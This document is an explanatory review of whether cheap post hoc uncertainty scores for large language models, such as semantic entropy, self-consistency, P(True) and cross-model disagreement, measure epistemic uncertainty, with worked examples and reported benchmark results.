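# Do cheap post hoc uncertainty methods for large language models measure epistemic uncertainty?

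## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how could one tell that a score measures it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It answers questions by picking one token after another. Its right and wrong answers tend to sound equally confident, so researchers have built many methods that give an answer an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the answer deserves less trust. This work is called uncertainty quantification.

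Many recent methods add an uncertainty score to an already trained model, and researchers often describe the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is roughly what the model does not know. For example, *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed functions inside a trained network with random ones whose average equals the original, and calls the resulting variances epistemic. Whether that label is correct depends on what "epistemic uncertainty" means, and researchers use the term in more than one way.

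### A coin and a Swahili word

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more relevant data could supply. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the answer itself, so more data would not remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing the toss of a fair coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give "head" a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary wouldResolve the Swahili question (the word means head), but no record of past tosses would help predict the next one.

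*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with two questions for language models. Only insulin is a correct answer to which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, while several drugs are reasonable answers to which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, some likelier than others. A model that spreads its probability over three drugs may therefore lack no relevant knowledge, but a model that spreads it over three hormones does.

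The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier. If the picture clearly shows an object unfamiliar to the classifier, a person may be able to name it, so deferral (passing the case to a person or a stronger model) makes sense. If something blocks the view of the object, a person can't identify it any better than the classifier can, so it makes more sense to take another picture.

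### The posterior, and two ways to split uncertainty

The usual way to quantify missing knowledge is Bayesian. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings would fit the training data about equally well. These settings may agree on common questions and differ on rare ones. Bayesian inference starts with a weight for every setting, chosen before using any data (the prior), multiplies it by the probability the setting assigns to the data, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over the parameter settings that remain plausible after training. There is less left to learn when the posterior is concentrated in one small region.

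Ordinary training finds a single setting of the model's parameters. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) point out in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that this setting is the posterior's peak, and that training discards the rest of the distribution. To measure epistemic uncertainty, a method that starts from the trained model must therefore recover what was discarded or find a substitute for it.

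Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires comparing the predictions of all plausible models before averaging them, because the average does not show how much they differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias could be anything. The average probability of heads is one half for both, though the plausible models disagree only about the second.

Write $\theta$ for a parameter setting drawn from the posterior, $p_\theta$ for its probabilities over the possible answers, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_\theta$ over the posterior. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures how spread out a distribution is: 0 bits for a certain answer, 1 bit for an even split between two. Then

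$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)] + I(y;\theta).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, called predictive entropy. The expected entropy, $\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$, is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the right parameter setting, so it represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, $I(y;\theta)$, is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, and it is the standard formula for epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all plausible models give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree.

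A second version uses variance. For one particular answer, let $p_\theta$ now be the single probability that a setting gives it. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta],$$

with the aleatoric part again first and the epistemic part after it.

Suppose the posterior puts half its probability on each of two models, and the question has two possible answers. In each row below, the averaged prediction is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit of entropy, or a variance of 0.25.

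| Probability of the first answer under the two models | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Aleatoric (variance) | Epistemic (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The coin corresponds to two models that both give 0.5, and the Swahili word to two models that are certain of opposite answers. In the last row, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.47 is the entropy of each model and 0.53 comes from their disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore 53 per cent of the total when measured by entropy, but 64 per cent when measured by variance. The split depends somewhat on the measure, even when the posterior is exact.

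Variance and mutual information sometimes differ by more. Suppose two models give 0.4 and 0.6, and another two give 0 and 0.2. Both pairs have the same gap and the same variance, 0.01, but the mutual information is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty ought to have. One is that shifting the whole set of plausible predictions up or down, without changing its spread, should not change the measure. Another is that complete ignorance should get the highest value. Mutual information has neither property. For the coin whose bias could be anything, it is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for two models that are certain of opposite outcomes.

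Grünefeld and colleagues adopt the variance version because they say it avoids such violations. It does avoid the one about sliding, but not the one about complete ignorance as Wimmer and colleagues define it. The coin of unknown bias has a variance of 1/12, lower than the 1/4 of the two opposed models, a weakness that Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted. It is also debatable how serious the violation is. Someone who learned the exact bias of that coin would usually still be quite unsure of the next toss, and 0.28 bits correctly measures how much knowing the bias would help. The objection holds only if epistemic uncertainty should mean how little one knows about the probabilities, regardless of how much that ignorance adds to doubt about the answer.

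*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information only estimates epistemic uncertainty, even when it is computed exactly. If epistemic uncertainty is what more data would remove, its true size is the predictive entropy now minus the predictive entropy after unlimited further data. Mutual information is the reduction expected under the model's own predictions of that data, which may be wrong. The paper tested the estimate on problems simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation, with between 1 and 1,000 observations. The estimate could be far off with few observations, and it improved as the model's predictions came to match the process that generated the data.

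### The distance from the truth

Other researchers skip the posterior and compare the model's answers with the right ones. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's. Tomov and colleagues take as total uncertainty the cross-entropy between them, which splits as

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p).$$

The entropy of the true distribution $p^*$ is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$, which is zero only when the model's distribution $p$ matches $p^*$. A model that answers 50/50 has a divergence of 0 for the fair coin but 1 bit for "kichwa", because only one answer there is correct. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies the same definition to each token that a language model generates, and counts any shortfall from an ideal model as epistemic, including those due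 to a poor architecture or imperfect training. This covers more than missing knowledge, since more data may not fix a poor architecture. Tomov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model could in principle represent the true distribution, so that any gap is reducible.

The two definitions are closely related. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence from each plausible model to the averaged prediction. If the truth were one of those models, drawn from the posterior, mutual information would equal the expected distance of the averaged prediction from the truth. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) works out this link, treating epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the loss a predictor incurs beyond that of the best possible predictor. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) derives a family of existing and new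 measures from the same idea.

Mutual information and the KL divergence can differ sharply when the posterior is a poor guide. Suppose that every plausible model gives "tail" a probability of 0.9 as the meaning of "kichwa", perhaps because the training text repeats a mistake, and gives the correct answer, "head", only 0.1. The mutual information is zero because the models agree, but the KL divergence is 3.3 bits. Tomov and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which half the models are certain of one answer, half are certain of another, and the true distribution is an even split. Mutual information is then at its maximum, but the KL divergence is zero because the average of the models matches the true distribution. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that there was still something to learn, since seeing each answer once would refute both kinds of model. But the KL divergence is the better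 measure for someone who only wants to know whether the prediction is good.

Computing mutual information requires a posterior but no knowledge of the right answers. Computing the KL divergence requires the true distribution, which is unknown when a model is in use, so researchers use the divergence as a reference measure on questions whose answer distribution they have already established. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula applied to a single answer distribution can recover the KL divergence. Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to drop the aleatoric–epistemic distinction and discuss a model's uncertainty, its predictive performance and the dispersion in the data separately. In their scheme, the KL divergence measures how well a model performs, and the model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of that.

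### Ignorance of things other than parameters

Both definitions take the question as given. But people's questions are often unclear, and then a model may not know what the person meant. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) contrast "What is 2+3?" with "Who is the president of this country?". A model cannot answer the second question without knowing which country is meant, however much it knows about politics. They classify this uncertainty as aleatoric because it comes from the input.

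Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that one can simply ask, so the uncertainty is reducible and by definition epistemic. Their proposal is to call epistemic whatever some available experiment would reduce. If $C$ is an extra piece of context and $x$ the question, the amount that $C$ would remove is

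$$H(y\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_C[H(y\mid x,C)],$$

which is mutual information again, with context in the place of parameters. The context may be a clarification of the person's intent. It may also be a different prompt template, or a different set of worked examples in the prompt, since language models are sensitive to both. The formula can even probe factual knowledge indirectly: if the answer to a question about some entity swings widely with whatever text precedes it, the model's stored knowledge of that entity is probably shaky.

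Before this proposal, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had argued that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setting. When two classes overlap on one measurement, adding another may separate them, and a learner can then resolve uncertainty that was aleatoric before. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider several objections to the proposal. To the objection that Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible outcome, and so may miss possibilities nobody has thought of, they reply that a language model already gives some probability to every possible text. To the objection that priors are arbitrary, they reply that the model itself can generate the alternatives for sources such as clarifications, but they concede the problem for matters outside its knowledge. Larger models may also make the whole subject redundant, but they answer that ambiguity is part of language and that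 some fields will always have little written about them. They admit the practical drawback that one has to guess the source of uncertainty before measuring it.

The argument is persuasive about what a deployed system should try to find out. It also means that calling uncertainty "epistemic" is incomplete until someone specifies the experiment that would reduce it. When a score is presented as showing what a model failed to learn, the experiment is to train the model on additional relevant data, and the score should respond to that training.

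### What "cheap" and "post hoc" cover

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, calls a method post hoc if it changes none of the model's parameters, which separates it from fine-tuning a few parameters and from full training. The survey also grades methods by how much computation they need. Every post hoc method it covers is graded low or medium, and every method that involves fine-tuning or full training is graded high. The high grade includes deep ensembles, which train several networks independently (usually five to ten, according to Wimmer and colleagues) and use the disagreement among them to approximate disagreement across the posterior. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) observes that this is prohibitive for models with billions of parameters,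 which is why methods that need only a few extra passes through one trained model are appealing.

Most of the cheap methods belong to four families:

- Answer sampling puts the same question to the model several times and measures how much the answers differ.
- Activation noise adds random numbers to activations, the values that the network computes internally for a given input, and measures how much the output moves.
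- Dataset variances come from running a reference dataset through the model, usually not its real training data, and turning the recorded activations into variances for new inputs. The method of Bergna and colleagues is of this kind.
- Last-layer perturbation leaves the body of the network alone and varies only the final layer's weights, for example by fitting a bell-shaped distribution around their trained values.

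*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) separates the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. This distinction matters because mutual information can be computed for any set of predictions, so it is easy to mistake the result for epistemic uncertainty. The result is epistemic uncertainty in the standard sense if the predictions come from a posterior. If they come from noise that an engineer chose, it measures sensitivity to that noise, unless someone has shown that the noise resembles the posterior.

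### Four tests

The definitions imply things that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should do, and one can check them without settling every dispute above.

1. The data test: the score shrinks as relevant training data grow.
2. The ignorance test: among questions of equal ambiguity, the score is higher where the model knows less.
3. The ambiguity test: when a question admits more valid answers and the model's knowledge stays the same, the score stays put.
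4. The arbitrariness test: the score's ranking of inputs does not depend on a noise scale or reference dataset that someone happened to choose.

The data test follows from the Bayesian account, in which the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes as data become unlimited. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, ran an early version on images, training on smaller and larger portions of a dataset. The epistemic estimate fell as the data grew, while the aleatoric one stayed roughly constant. De Jong and colleagues tested this more systematically by retraining classifiers on seven portions, from 1 to 100 per cent of the data. With the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimate fell as expected. With an alternative based on variances of the network's raw outputs, it did not fall consistently under two of the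 four posterior approximations they tried. Repeating this on a large language model would mean pretraining it seven times, so the evidence there has to come from small models or from comparing questions, as the ignorance test does.

A score can pass the data and ignorance tests and still fail to isolate ignorance. De Jong and colleagues call this the total uncertainty trap. Total uncertainty rises both when knowledge is missing and when a question is ambiguous, so it can't separate the two. Only the ambiguity test detects this problem. De Jong and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, from none to all in steps of 10 per cent, which adds ambiguity and leaves the inputs unchanged. The estimate based on raw outputs rose with the noise, so it clearly failed the test. The entropy version held fairly steady until all the labels were random, when it fell. They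 prove that an estimate can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart if and only if it tracks the intended one and ignores the other, provided one accepts their definitions of tracking and ignoring in terms of correlation.

Mutual information can't be expected to stay perfectly constant as a question's ambiguity changes. The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total uncertainty, which is at most 1 bit for two answers, so the epistemic part must be zero when the model rates a question as maximally ambiguous. The formula may therefore explain a small drift in the score under the ambiguity test, but a large rise is a fault of the method.

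The arbitrariness test checks whether choices unrelated to the model's knowledge change which questions get the highest scores. Doubling every score is harmless because it preserves the ranking. Grünefeld and colleagues give an example of a harmful choice with DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts by topic. They used posts from one group of topics at a time to estimate how freely each parameter could vary. Each time, the scores for those topics were too low relative to the scores for the other topics. A true posterior also depends on a choice of prior, but a prior is a stated assumption whose influence fades as data accumulate, unlike the influence of a noise scale picked by hand.

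### Measuring ignorance, tracking it, predicting errors

Published evaluations of language model scores seldom include these tests. Tomov and colleagues note that researchers mostly check whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. For example, 5 wrong answers and 10 right ones form 50 such pairs, and if the wrong answer scores higher in 40 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

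AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show that a score has the right size, or that a score of zero means the model has nothing left to learn. It also doesn't explain why the scores fall in that order. If longer questions happen to be harder, question length will have an AUROC above 0.5, even though it doesn't measure ignorance, and the correlation may disappear on another set of questions. A score that measures ignorance should keep tracking it when the questions change, including when some of them have several right answers.

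A score can measure epistemic uncertainty well and still predict errors poorly. If a model's training data are wrong, every plausible parameter setting may give the same wrong answer, and even an exact posterior would then show no epistemic uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues compared their score, which takes a single forward and backward pass through the model, with reference Bayesian computations on small artificial problems, and the two mostly agreed well. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the same score predicted a language model's errors barely better than chance. We can't tell from this result alone whether the approximation failed at the larger scale or the model's parameter uncertainty had little to do with its mistakes.

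## What does the spread of a model's repeated answers measure?

Answer sampling needs only the model's output. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Several popular scores measure how much the answers differ.

### Ten answers to one question

The best known of these scores is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute in three steps:

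1. Draw several answers, usually ten, at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the model's probabilities below 1 and flattens them above 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Give each group the combined probability of its answers, rescale the groups to add up to one, and take the entropy. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace them, and this simpler version works about as well.

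One of their examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C in various wordings, three name G12D and one names an unrelated protein. Using the shares, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx 1.30\text{ bits}.$$

Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would count as ten outcomes and give 3.32 bits. The grouping can be wrong, however. If two of the six correct answers add that the drug binds permanently, a strict judge may group them separately, which raises the score to 1.85 bits even though the model's uncertainty about the target has not changed. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which the judge separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". Ten answers are also a small sample. If a tenth of the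 model's probability lies on other answers, there is still about a 35 per cent chance that all ten samples will agree.

Self-consistency is simpler. One version, described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, which is 0.6 here. This share doesn't depend on how the remaining answers are distributed. If the other four samples had named four different targets, self-consistency would still be 0.6, but semantic entropy would be 1.77 bits.

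Token entropy needs only one answer. It is the average or maximum entropy of the model's probabilities across the tokens in that answer, so it reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts.

P(True) uses the model to judge its own answer. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists the model's sampled answers and one proposed answer, followed by the options "true" and "false". The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to "true". Their prompt also contained up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts, so this version uses some labelled data. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) combines the two ideas by turning the groups of sampled answers into the options of a multiple-choice question and measuring the probability that the model gives to each option. It remained competitive with only two additional samples.

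Farquhar and colleagues compared the scores on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from 2023. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for the entropy of whole answers without grouping. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps to predict errors, but this result does not show which kind of uncertainty the score measures.

### Aleatoric, total or epistemic?

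Researchers have given the spread of a model's repeated answers three different labels. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, treat it as aleatoric uncertainty. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, write that semantic entropy and related measures capture only total uncertainty. They also describe a scheme by Hou and colleagues that labels as epistemic any spread that remains after the question is clarified, which is all of the spread if the question needs no clarification. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, though they attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge.

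The entropy decomposition classes the spread of repeated answers as aleatoric because all the samples come from one parameter setting $\theta$. Their entropy, $H(p_\theta)$, belongs to the aleatoric term, and a single setting cannot show disagreement between settings. The algebra is correct, but the spread can include uncertainty that more information would remove, which the definition of aleatoric uncertainty excludes. A model that has never encountered "kichwa" may answer "head" half the time and "tail" half the time. This spread is 1 bit, and looking the word up in a dictionary would remove all of it.

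A single network can spread its probability like this because of how it is trained. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. When the preceding text leaves several continuations open, the model minimises its average penalty by giving each one a probability equal to its frequency in such situations. This holds whether the continuation is truly random or merely unpredictable from what the model has learned. One set of weights can therefore produce predictions that already average over what the model has not learned, which is the argument for calling the spread total uncertainty.

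This argument is easiest to make precise when the model learns from examples in its prompt. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Under this theorem, if the probability of a series of examples never depends on their order, the predictions are those of a Bayesian model that averages over some hidden parameter. This parameter describes the task, such as the bias of a coin whose tosses are in the prompt. It is separate from the network's weights, which stay fixed. So the two camps are partly talking about different unknowns. The spread can contain a lot of epistemic uncertainty about the coin's bias even though it contains none about the weights.

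How much it contains is the subject of the missing-data account of Bayesian prediction, which Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, apply to language models. In this account, not knowing a parameter amounts to not having seen the rest of the data. One can therefore let the model generate the missing observations itself, add them to the prompt, and check how much its uncertainty falls. Write $D$ for the real examples, $z$ for the imagined ones and $y$ for the answer. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the epistemic part is

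$$H(y\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[H(y\mid D,z)\big].$$

For a Bayesian model, this difference approaches the mutual information as the amount of imagined data grows without limit, provided the data are informative enough. With a finite amount, the difference is a lower bound on the mutual information. Wang and Holmes use a more general version that replaces entropy with a loss suited to the task, such as poor translation quality.

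A coin-toss example shows what this adds to plain sampling. The table gives the entropy, in bits, of an ideal Bayesian predictor's forecast for the next toss.

| Coin | No imagined tosses | One | Four | Unlimited | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias could be anything | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

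Repeatedly asking for the next toss gives only the first column of numbers, which is the same for all three coins. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because each answer starts from the same prompt and can't affect the next.

The method depends on the language model behaving like a consistent Bayesian, and Jayasekera and colleagues point out that language models often don't. A consistent Bayesian would make the same prediction whatever the order of the examples, and averaging its predictions over the imagined answers would give back the original prediction. To bring the model closer to this behavior, they average its predictions over shuffled orderings of the examples and exclude imagined questions that shift the average prediction too much.

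Wang and Holmes tested whether separating epistemic from total uncertainty is useful in practice. Three models translated English sentences into Tamil and Kurdish with four example translations in the prompt, and the most uncertain sentences went to a more expensive prompt with 128 examples. With the two GPT-4o models, choosing sentences by the epistemic estimate always beat choosing them at random, but choosing by total uncertainty did not. The epistemic estimate also beat total uncertainty in more than 75 per cent of resampled test sets for five of the six combinations of model and language. Separating out the epistemic part would not have given this advantage if the spread were already a good measure of what further examples could fix.

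For facts stored in the weights, there is less direct evidence that the spread measures total uncertainty. A model that averages over what it doesn't know should at least be well calibrated, meaning that its expected success matches its actual success. On five sets of questions, Wang and Holmes found that a sampling-based score was generally better calibrated than P(True) or confidence stated in words. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw common falsehoods from people and models. Good calibration on average supports treating the spread as total uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much of the spread on a given question is due to ignorance.

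"Total" is therefore the best of the three labels, to the extent that the model is calibrated. This also means the spread fails the ambiguity test, because a model gives more varied answers to a question with more valid answers, even when the model has learned them all. *Entropy Is Not Enough* reports that current scores work well only when questions have no aleatoric uncertainty. In response to this limitation, researchers have proved theorems on when entropy tracks epistemic uncertainty and tried to separate it from aleatoric uncertainty by iterative prompting.

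### The same wrong answer every time

Some ignorance also produces no spread at all. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Semantic entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot detect such errors, and give misconceptions learned from training data as one cause.

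Tan and colleagues measured how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
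| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition. Every self-consistent error has the lowest possible score, so it can at best tie with a right answer. If 80 per cent of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.4. The other rows are more informative, because those methods don't rely on agreement between samples and still do worse on self-consistent errors. Even the classifier, which was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, had an AUROC about 0.1 lower on these errors in most cases.

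Some of these errors may be less consistent than they look, because Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5. If the answer depends on one token, and the model assigns 0.9 probability to one option and 0.1 to another, then lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the 0.9 to 0.988. All 15 samples then agree 83 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent at temperature 1. Sampling at a higher temperature would therefore expose some of these errors, but not those where the model assigns nearly all the probability to its wrong answer.

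Across nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors in which the wrong answer varied between repeats became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. The spread of answers therefore revealed a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

A score that misses a self-consistent error has not necessarily missed epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense, because even an exact posterior can leave no uncertainty about a mistake that the training text repeats. But other parameter settings might have fitted the text equally well and given different answers, and samples from one setting could not reveal that. Results from Tan and colleagues hint at which case is more common. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent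 error, so most of these errors are evidently not ones that every large model learns from the web. However, Llama3.1-70B is five times as large, so it may simply have learned more.

### Is it all just clustering?

In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), Chen, Da, Liu and Wei regard the failure on confident errors as a flaw in the whole approach. Clustering sorts data points into groups by similarity, and one can measure how tight the groups are without learning whether they correspond to anything real. Chen and colleagues argue that the mainstream scores do the same with a model's outputs, and so measure consistency rather than correctness.

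Semantic entropy clearly involves clustering. Another family of methods links the answers in a graph by their similarity and computes an effective number of meanings. For the sotorasib answers, this number would be three if each pair were scored as either fully similar or not similar at all. The evidence that P(True) involves clustering is weaker. It is a plot of activations from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy separate regions. Any network that makes a yes-or-no judgement would probably produce this pattern, even if its judgements were always correct. Chen and colleagues exempt token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels.

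They also compared the 10 per cent of questions that each method rates as most uncertain. For a pair of methods, they divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.13 for semantic entropy and the graph method, and 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True). Two random selections would give about 0.05. Such low agreement counts against the idea that these scores measure one underlying quantity, and also against the claim that the methods are all the same procedure.

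Another objection is that the scores depend on settings such as the temperature, the number of samples and the threshold for treating two answers as equivalent. Near temperature zero, all answers are identical, so the AUROC of a sampling method falls to 0.5. But Farquhar and colleagues did not find semantic entropy particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Temperature 1 is also less arbitrary than other values, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

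The comparison with clustering leaves out where the answers come from. The size of each group estimates a probability, and training fitted the model's probabilities to text written by people who were often right. A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that hasn't can give many different wrong answers. Agreement therefore predicts correctness without any labels, as the average AUROC of 0.790 shows. A classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on labelled activations averaged only 0.687, and it did worse when the questions differed from those in its training data.

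Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate such averages and that the most dangerous errors are the confident ones. Tan and colleagues' results support this. Chen and colleagues propose judging a score by the share of errors it catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1 per cent of right answers. At that false alarm rate, semantic entropy would have to miss every error on which the samples agree.

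They also consider the objection that uncertainty concerns what a model believes, true or not. They reply that a score which faithfully reports confidence in a falsehood is useless as a safeguard. That is a reasonable demand on a safeguard, but even an exact posterior may not meet it. The spread's sensitivity to questions with several right answers is a more direct objection to calling it epistemic, and the clustering argument barely addresses this.

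### Asking other models

If one model's samples cannot reveal a confident mistake, a second model's might. Hamidieh and colleagues compare the answers of the model under assessment with those of other models. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the assessed model, $q$ an answer from one of the others, and $s$ the similarity of two answers in meaning. Their epistemic score is the similarity within the model minus the similarity between models:

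$$\mathrm{EU}=\mathbb{E}[s(r,r')]-\mathbb{E}[s(r,q)].$$

Suppose similarity is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If a model always answers G12D and all the others answer G12C, the model has a spread of 0 but an epistemic score of 1. Hamidieh and colleagues add the spread and the epistemic score to get total uncertainty. Because the spread is $1-\mathbb{E}[s(r,r')]$, the within-model terms cancel and the total is $1-\mathbb{E}[s(r,q)]$, which measures how much the model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

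The epistemic score can be negative, unlike mutual information. The ten sotorasib answers have a within-model similarity of $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46$. If every other model always gives the correct answer, the between-model similarity is 0.6 and the score is −0.14, although the assessed model is wrong four times in ten. Hamidieh and colleagues note in an appendix that the formula contains only part of a standard distance between distributions. The missing part involves the similarity of the other models' answers to one another, and including it would make the result positive.

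Their main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five developers, on ten tasks including trivia, mathematics, translation and summarisation. They compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five, so that both methods used ten answers. Averaged over the models, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.73 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.77 to 0.82 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.53 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The large gains reported in translation are less certain, because each task had only 100 questions and accuracies were above 90 per cent, so each AUROC was calculated from fewer than ten wrong answers.

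On TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, while even 20 answers from a single model gave only 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model. The five-model method needs no training, but running the models one after another on a single processor took about 60 per cent longer than drawing the same number of answers from one model.

The epistemic score performed much worse by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.60 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on NQ-open, another set of factual questions. It was most useful among answers with very little spread, where wrong answers had clearly higher scores than right ones. It also worked better on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. Cross-model disagreement can fail the ambiguity test too, because the score is high when a question has several valid answers and each model prefers a different one, even though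 the disagreement doesn't come from a lack of knowledge.

### Can five models stand in for a posterior?

Hamidieh and colleagues require the set of models to cover plausible alternatives and to be more diverse than slight variations of one model, with each model weighted by its credibility. They argue that models of similar size from different developers meet these conditions, and that equal weights are suitable because the models are similarly accurate. They also warn that models with similar training data may share mistakes, in which case their disagreement underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

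Whether shared training data is a defect depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. Models drawn from a Bayesian posterior share all their training data and differ only where the data allow it. If every model repeats a falsehood from the same web pages, low disagreement may therefore be correct under the Bayesian definition, even though the answers are far from the truth. Under that definition, the data that the models do not share are the bigger problem. One developer's model may have seen a fact that another's never did, and the models were fine-tuned differently, so their disagreement partly reflects these differences rather than what one model's training data left undecided.

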